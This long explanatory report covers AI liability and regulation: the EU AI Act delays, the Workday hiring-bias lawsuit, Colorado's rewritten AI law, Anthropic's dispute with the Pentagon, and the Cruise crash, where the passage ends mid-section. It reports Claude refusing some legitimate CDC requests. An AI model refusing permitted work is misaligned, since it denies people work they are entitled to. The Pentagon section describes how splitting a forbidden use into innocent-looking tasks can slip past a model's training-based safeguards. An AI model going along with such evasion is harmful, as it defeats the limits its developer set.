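The sixteen-month delay for Annex III systems also means that more of them may never have to comply, because the high-risk rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they start unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to further copies of the same model, and it gives makers a reason not to redesign their systems, even to improve them. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply, but their providers and deployers have until August 2030. The delay matters most for harms such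 as discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

A short delay was probably justified, since a conformity assessment without agreed standards would have been expensive and not very informative. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. If the standards are late again, companies could ask for another delay in 2027 on the same grounds.

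### Do deployers have the information they need?

Deployers that use an AI system as sold mostly have the information they need to carry out their duties under the Act, although critics object that deployers lack it. Those duties largely concern the deployer's own conduct. A hospital, for example, knows who its staff are, how it has trained them and what data it feeds into a tool, and the provider must supply usable instructions. The Act does not require the hospital to explain or certify the model.

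Monitoring is harder, especially when several systems work together. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four tools from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor updates its tool, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is within the vendor's approved plan, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it and no single vendor has broken a rule. Only the hospital knows how the tools are connected, but it may not know how the scores have changed or what range of scores the alarm's maker tested.

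The objection is strongest for deployers that become providers. Their new duties require knowledge of how someone else built and tested the system, and a supplier may withhold that information by excluding high-risk uses or invoking trade secrets. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune a general-purpose model without knowing how its developer built it. But moving all the duties to the model developer would not work either, because the developer cannot assess a children's triage tool it has never heard of. Wang and colleagues would regulate particular uses and the whole chain of risk around them.

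AI agents are likely to widen these gaps. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act rests on the assumption that systems have clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and distinct human roles, whereas agents choose their own tools and adapt as they work. A deployer may therefore be unable to tell from the provider's documentation what an agent will do in the deployer's offices.

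No authority has yet enforced the high-risk duties, so all of this rests on readings of the law and hypothetical cases. The Omnibus partly met the objection by specifying what an original provider must hand over and by making refusal punishable. But it also postponed Article 25, so suppliers do not have to comply with it before December 2027. Until then, a hospital that wants to adapt a tool can ask the model's developer for the general documentation the Act already requires, but it will have to negotiate with the vendor for the rest, preferably before buying the tool.

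## Hiring software: the Workday lawsuit and Colorado's rewritten law

Employers that screen job applicants with software usually buy it from another company. The vendor designs the scoring and the employer uses it, but the rejection email an applicant gets may not mention the software or its vendor. Congress wrote the main American discrimination laws decades before such tools existed, with employers and employment agencies in mind, so it is unclear whether they apply to a software vendor. That question has been before a federal court since 2023, in a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of personnel software. Colorado's legislature tried to answer it by statute in 2024, then replaced the statute in 2026 before it had taken effect.

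### Mobley's claim and the agent theory

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and that every one turned him down, according to the summary of his complaint in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing contract work with much the same requirements. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person had read his application.

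Most of the case rests on *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data and on personality tests that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on. His CV includes his degree from Morehouse and his graduation year, 1995, from which software could infer his race and approximate age.

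Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss the case, arguing that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency. In July 2024 she let the disparate impact claims proceed. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held that a company becomes an agent when an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. In a 1982 case, a pension administrator was held liable for using mortality tables that gave women lower benefits. Lin saw no reason why the administrator would have escaped liability if it had instead sold the employer a program that did the same calculation. Rejecting applicants is traditionally an employer's job, and Workday's website advertised that its software could speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning" candidates.

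At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers to imagine that a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, and that employers use it without knowing. The lawyers accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter. So unless the law covers the vendor, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

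The example is a good argument for the agent theory in general but helps Mobley's own case less, because an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how its tool works, so rejected applicants could still sue the employer. The practical argument is better, because without a claim against Workday, Mobley would have to sue more than 100 employers separately, and each could produce evidence only about its own applicants. As Lin noted, Workday is the common factor in all the rejections.

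She also limited when a software vendor counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and rejects everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A vendor's liability as an agent therefore depends on whether its software takes part in that decision or merely carries out the employer's own criteria.

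Lin rejected three other claims:

- Workday was not an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself.
- Mobley had not shown intentional discrimination. Even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, knowledge is not intent, though he could ask to revive the claim if evidence of intent emerged.
- He could not sue Workday under California law for helping its customers to discriminate, because he had not identified a customer that did so or alleged that Workday knew.

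California law came back into the case in June 2026, when Lin allowed Mobley and three further plaintiffs to sue Workday under the state's discrimination law for its own conduct. Workday had argued that as an agent it could be liable only if its customers were, but the state's supreme court had already ruled out that defence in 2023, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A vendor in this position has its own duty not to discriminate, whatever its customers did. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, the claims can include people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere.

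At this stage of a case, American judges must assume the facts in the complaint are true. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

### From one applicant to 15,000

Federal age discrimination law lets people with similar claims sue together in a *collective action*, which each person must choose to join. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify applicants aged forty or over who had used Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations".

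Workday objected that nobody fitted this description because it did not make recommendations. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought someone marked "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a recruiter made the final decision. She left the lawyers to agree on exactly what would count as a denial. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might be entitled to join the lawsuit. Lin answered that the number of people a company was accused of discriminating against did not excuse it from notifying them.

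The test for sending notices requires little more than a plausible claim that the applicants faced a common practice, and Workday could challenge the group again once both sides had gathered evidence. More than 15,000 people joined. In January 2026, Lin said there was evidence that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could handle a class action, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

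The age claims also depend on whether job applicants can sue for disparate impact under the age discrimination statute, which is unsettled. Workday argued that only existing employees can, but Lin disagreed in March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought this unsurprising because courts and regulators had accepted such claims from applicants for years. But two federal appeals courts had read the statute as Workday did, in 2016 and 2019. In July, Lin refused to let the company appeal immediately, so all 15,000 people may spend years on a claim that a higher court then rules out.

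They can expect less help from the federal government than Mobley had at first. When Workday tried to have the case dismissed, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported him and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms. The guidance later disappeared, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The order did not stop individuals from suing, so private cases like this one matter more.

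### Workday's reply

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse a separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Each decides whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them, and its recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court would have to examine each job separately to determine whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

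The features do differ. Candidate Skills Match is Workday's own. Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which brings past applicants to recruiters' attention, came with a company called HiredScore that Workday bought in 2024. The two companies trained them on different data, so evidence of bias in one may show nothing about the others. (Fetch also looks more like the work of an employment agency than the screening that Mobley first complained about, but Lin had dismissed that theory for good before it came up.)

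Workday's argument that its customers are free to ignore the scores is weaker. Lin had already held in 2025 that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which applicants can suffer even if a particular recruiter gives the score little weight. When a recruiter with 400 applications chooses to open only those marked "strong", the software's ratings determine which applications are read.

To belong to the group, a person must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application. Workday's best argument is that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software had caused the rejections.

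Workday adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little, since most job applications fail anyway. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, 96 of every 100 applications would fail without it and 98 with it. Applicants would report much the same results even though the feature had halved their chances. A proper test would compare interview rates by age for a large number of applicants, with and without each feature.

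Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members can still sue individually, but few people would pay for a statistical study to contest one rejection.

### Who has the evidence

The applicants lack that evidence partly because of two rulings in May 2026 by Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles document disputes in the case. She refused their requests for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' applicant data, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood.

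Beeler held that legal privilege protected the tests. Workday had said that it tested Candidate Skills Match "at the direction and under the guidance of its legal counsel", according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. The applicants argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler decided that a company can disclose that it runs tests without having to disclose the results.

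Workday's contracts make applicant data the property of its customers (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so Beeler found that Workday did not control it. Some customers, however, had told applicants to get the data from Workday. Beeler urged everyone to cooperate. She did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff and the reports might show what it knew about the tools' effects.

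Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay privileged. The advice has some merit, because a company might not test at all if it expected the results to become evidence against it, and a lawyer who sees a bad result can tell the client to fix the tool. But it also means that the employers who rely on a tool, and the people it scores, may never see the best evidence about whether it is fair. Workday can properly argue in court that its opponents have not proved their case, but its customers should not take that lack of proof as evidence that its tools treat older applicants equally.

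### Why Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, would have required someone to look for bias before a hiring tool reached applicants. Developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*, which included unlawful unequal effects as well as intentional bias. The law defined high-risk systems as those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters.

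Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. He worried about the burden on technology companies and objected that the law regulated the results of AI systems, regardless of intent. (Disparate impact law has long done the same for employers' decisions.) In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a shorter law, largely because of disputes over liability. One draft would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. Consumer advocates wanted developers to be liable for their tools, but the technology industry opposed liability for how customers used them. The legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

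Opposition then also came from outside the state. In an executive order signed in December 2025, Trump singled out Colorado's law, suggesting that it might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce it over the summer while a replacement was on the way, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The court's order did not decide whether the law was valid, but it left legislators with two weeks to replace a statute that nobody was about to enforce.

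Colorado legislators passed SB 26-189 with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned at the time that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start.

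### The two laws compared

The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Like Lin, the legislators left out ordinary spreadsheets. The right-hand column below follows the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

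| | SB 24-205 (2024, never in force) | SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, training data and limitations; how they tested for discrimination and reduced it; what deployers need for an impact assessment | Intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for monitoring and human review, and significant updates |
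| Deployers' internal checks | A risk management programme and yearly impact assessments, with relief for small firms | Records, kept for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of a bad outcome | The main reasons, how and how far the system contributed, and the data it used | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the tool's role; more detail on request |
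| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Fault in discrimination cases | Not covered | Courts divide it between developer and deployer by relative fault |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Developer's duty of care covers only intended and contracted uses | Developer is not liable under the new fault rules |
| Indemnities | Not covered | Void if they cover a party's own discrimination |
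| Time to correct violations | No fixed period, but a defence for firms that find and fix a problem and follow a recognised risk framework | 60 days if the attorney general thinks correction possible, except for knowing or repeated violations; this rule ends in 2030 |
| Who enforces the law's own duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Applicants lose the most from the changes in the first three rows. Under the 2024 law, a vendor had to document its bias testing and an employer had to assess the tool every year. Either had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had discriminated. The new law requires a developer to disclose the limitations it knows about but not to look for others, so a vendor that never tests its tool for age bias doesn't have to disclose what a test would have found.

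In return, the new law is much clearer about who is liable. A developer can be liable alongside the employer in a state discrimination case, and Workday has spent years contesting that kind of liability under federal law. The developer's share depends on its fault, and the law creates no new joint and several liability, though it leaves any that already exists in place. The law protects developers when a tool is used in unintended ways, but not if they intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for that use. A vendor that advertises its tool for ranking applicants therefore cannot rely on a contract term that forbids ranking.

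The rule on indemnities may change behaviour the most. A vendor with more bargaining power than its customers can ordinarily make them promise to indemnify it, which weakens its reason to make the tool fairer. The new law voids any promise to indemnify a vendor or an employer for losses from its own discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, told companies to review their AI contracts immediately. Vendors and employers may still buy insurance, and a customer can still indemnify a vendor that has supplied the required documents if the customer uses the tool for something other than its intended purpose.

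Enforcement will probably be light. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one employee. Attorney General Weiser must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, and may define "materially influence" more precisely. These rules reopen much of the old disagreement between business and consumer groups. If a score counts as a material influence only when it decides the outcome, an employer can avoid most of the law by having a recruiter click "reject". Under a very broad definition, employers would have to send explanations about software that made no practical difference, and applicants would soon stop reading them.

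### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper in Denver applies for a job with a large retailer. The retailer uses a screening tool as its vendor intended. The tool marks her application "low", the recruiter opens only the higher-scoring ones, and she gets a rejection. Neither she nor the retailer knows that the tool tends to give lower scores to people with long careers.

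If the 2024 law had been in force, the vendor would have had to document how it checked for discrimination, and the retailer would have had to assess the tool each year, so one of them might have found the pattern before she applied. After rejecting her, the retailer would have had to tell her its main reasons and let her appeal, with a person reviewing the decision if feasible. The attorney general could have demanded the companies' documents and sued either of them for carelessness, although a company that had done all the required paperwork would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. She could not have sued under the law herself. To get compensation, she would have needed a claim under ordinary discrimination law, and the vendor could have argued, as Workday does, that it was neither her employer nor the employer's agent.

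Under the new law, she will see a link about automated screening on the retailer's careers page. Within 30 days of the decision, the retailer must tell her what part the tool played and how to find out its name, version and developer, and the kinds of data it used. She can correct factual mistakes, though not the score itself, and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must look at the underlying evidence, presumably including her application, rather than simply defer to the score. But the retailer may answer that it received 3,000 applications and that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable. If it ignores her altogether, the attorney general can give it 60 days to fix the violation, and she would then receive the explanation late and no compensation.

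She can also sue both companies for discrimination under existing state law. If she wins $100,000, the court might find the vendor 70% at fault for building the tool and the retailer 30% at fault for relying on it without any checks. The vendor would then bear its $70,000 share even if their contract makes the retailer cover all the vendor's losses, because that clause is void. But if the vendor had sold the tool only to recommend training courses to existing staff, and the retailer had used it on applicants without the vendor's encouragement, the vendor would owe nothing under these rules. A promise by the retailer to cover the vendor's legal costs could then stand.

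The retailer's letter would help her with a problem many of the 15,000 people in the Workday case now face, because it would show that the tool had influenced the decision and who had made it. She would still have to prove that the tool disadvantages older applicants, and one rejection cannot show that. She would need either the vendor's own test results or the scores and ages of many other applicants, which are in the retailer's files.

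The 2024 law would have served her better on this point. Beeler protected Workday's tests partly because the company had run them for legal advice and had not given the data to a regulator. A vendor would have found it much harder to claim this about tests it ran to meet a legal duty and had to describe to its customers. Now that the duty is gone, a vendor in Colorado can have its lawyers direct the testing, as Workday did, or decide not to test at all.

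## A customer that wanted fewer limits: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Workday's defence is that its customers decide how to use its software. Developers of general-purpose AI models often try to restrict what customers do through a *usage policy*, a list of forbidden uses that customers must accept to get the model. Most customers have to take the policy as it is, but in early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drop its last two restrictions on military use. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor.

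### The two forbidden uses

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the department has had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means killing without a human decision. The department gave Anthropic a top secret security clearance while these restrictions were in force, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

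That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on another of the department's platforms. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two restrictions. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. He said he might instead treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

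Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment and was negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

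### How a usage policy works, and what it loses on classified systems

A usage policy protects people through contract terms that prohibit certain uses, technical controls that make some of those uses harder, and monitoring that lets the developer find violations and cut the customer off. Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls or can monitor.

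| Part of the safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Full usage policy | Shorter policy, accepted by the contractors whose platforms carry Claude |
| Technical enforcement | Training, plus safeguards that can step in during use | Training only; the monitoring tool cannot intervene |
| View of actual use | Monitoring can detect harmful activity in real time | Anthropic sees neither the prompts nor the tool's risk scores |
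| Remedy for a breach | Suspend the account, end the contract or sue | End the contract, withhold new versions or sue, but not shut down a model already installed |

The details about Claude Gov come from Anthropic's own witnesses, but the department offered no evidence to contradict these details. Lin called the policy for the department "a purely contractual limit". If officials had broken it, Anthropic would probably have found out only from the department, a contractor or a leak. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the evidence would be classified and the people harmed, like the hospital patients discussed earlier, would not be parties to the contract.

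Training still applies when a model moves to a customer's systems, because it shapes the model itself, but it is imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Training can also miss a forbidden use if officials split it into tasks that look innocent. A model asked to match two lists of addresses cannot tell whether the result will go into a surveillance database.

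The two restrictions therefore depended almost entirely on the department keeping its word. They could still have had some effect, because a written prohibition gives the department's lawyers a reason to stop a project, and officials who ignore it cannot later blame the developer for supplying an unsuitable tool. There may also be few other written limits. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

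### Who should set the limits

The department's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) adds that armed forces that depend on an AI system need to know it will be available, which is uncertain if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

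Michael gave two examples of the problem. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions, which would be unworkable in combat. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified this as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But before the department acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there was no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

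Anthropic had a different argument for each restriction. On weapons, Amodei said that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. Manufacturers routinely make this kind of engineering judgment, as when a crane maker refuses to rate a crane for a load it has not tested. Better models and better tests could show that the restriction was no longer necessary.

Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main point about surveillance was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Separate pieces of lawfully obtained information may reveal little until software combines them for millions of people. The accountability argument is stronger here, because Anthropic has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit, and Congress can change the law. However, under the "all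 lawful uses" clause, the department's lawyers rather than Congress would in practice have decided what was lawful, often in secret.

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would barely have constrained the department, but Anthropic would also have given up little by dropping them, unless the department's intentions or its reading of the law later changed.

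Hegseth overstated what Anthropic was asking for when he used the word "veto". The company could refuse to let the department do certain things with Claude, but it could not stop the department from doing them with another model. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The department's concern would be much stronger if only one company could supply what it needed, or if switching took so long that the vendor could exploit the delay. On these facts, it seems reasonable both for Anthropic to decline the contract and for the department to buy elsewhere. Forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to justify.

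### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. According to OpenAI's "Our agreement with the Department of War" (2026), the contract permits use for all lawful purposes, and its limits on autonomous weapons rely mainly on existing law and the department's own policies. After criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had. The department would use the models only through the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters and the involvement of some of its security-cleared staff.

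Other developers kept fewer limits. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. Google's contract said the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave the company no right to veto lawful decisions.

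Anthropic thus had the firmest prohibitions but almost no means of enforcing them, while OpenAI accepted looser ones and kept some ability to see and block what its models did. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". That seems too harsh, because filters and security-cleared staff can catch things that a contract cannot. But a filter cannot determine whether a surveillance programme is legal, and a developer that has agreed to all lawful uses has little ground to object to what its staff see.

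### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different statutes. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that this language refers to covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

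The department had also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. The department later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin was unconvinced, because the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violated the company's right to free speech. She also found that officials had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. Her ruling left the department free to stop using Claude.

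In the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit on 25 September upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning of the two judges in the majority. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the judges held that the person's motives do not matter. They reasoned that Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department could not use models "trapped in amber" for ever. Disagreeing with Lin, they also found that the department had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of anything the company had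 said about AI policy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading seems better, because the department can protect itself from an open disagreement by not buying the product. The government argued in Lin's court that ordinary purchasing powers do not deal adequately with subcontractors, but Lin noted that existing rules already provide ways to exclude them. The majority's reading is also awkward for AI safety, because a developer that openly trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, as developers routinely do, could count as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court,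 complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other government business.

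### What it cost, and whether the effects lasted

TechCrunch, citing the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a single day after OpenAI announced its deal, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Those figures show a burst of anger at OpenAI and interest in its rival, but not how many people changed their habits permanently. In the appeal, retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google backed briefs for Anthropic. These were organised groups, so their support tells us little about what most Americans thought.

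Business customers were more worried. Before Lin's first order, more than 100 of them contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. That forecast was never tested, because the measures were in force for only a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing between April and June, but Lin had suspended the measures by then.

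Legal advisers made the measures more effective than the law allowed. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no statutory power to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. By then, several law firms had sent alerts suggesting that contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with the company. This was sensible advice for each client, since losing military contracts could cost far more than changing AI supplier. But when many contractors follow such advice, an unlawful order can cause much of its harm before a court strikes it down. The September ruling gave lawyers firmer grounds for caution. After it, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

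The department's own move away from Anthropic has lasted longest. Constantin reports that it had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to move the rest within weeks. But in April, while the department was still defending the ban in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun to deploy it.

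## Driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo each built their own driverless cars and ran the taxi service that used them, so each was both developer and deployer. Each could therefore see how its technology was used, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Department of Defense did with Claude. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo. In 2023 both services were carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Cruise lost its permission to do so within a month of a crash that October, and GM gave up on the taxi business fourteen months after the crash. Waymo kept growing, although California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026.

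### The crash of 2 October 2023

Two outside firms investigated the crash for Cruise. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car had done. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license driverless taxis.

At about 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a red light at Market Street. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She went over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and the Nissan's driver fled.

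A human driver in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit her too, in Exponent's view. The car started to brake only a quarter of a second before the impact, but an earlier reaction might not have prevented it. (In its statement on releasing the report, Cruise was more definite, and wrote that the car "unavoidably" struck her.)

The car then ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, off to one side, so the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. The car drove on for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. It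 stopped only because one of its wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The Nissan's driver was therefore mainly to blame for the collision, and Cruise's software for the dragging. Over the next day, Cruise's managers talked a great deal about the driver's fault but very little about the software's.

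### Who knew about the dragging

Cruise set up an emergency chat channel that more than 200 employees joined. At first they had only a 14-second video, which did not show the dragging. News reports were blaming Cruise without mentioning the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement had left it out. One vice-president wrote that the company was "under siege", and correcting the story became the main task.

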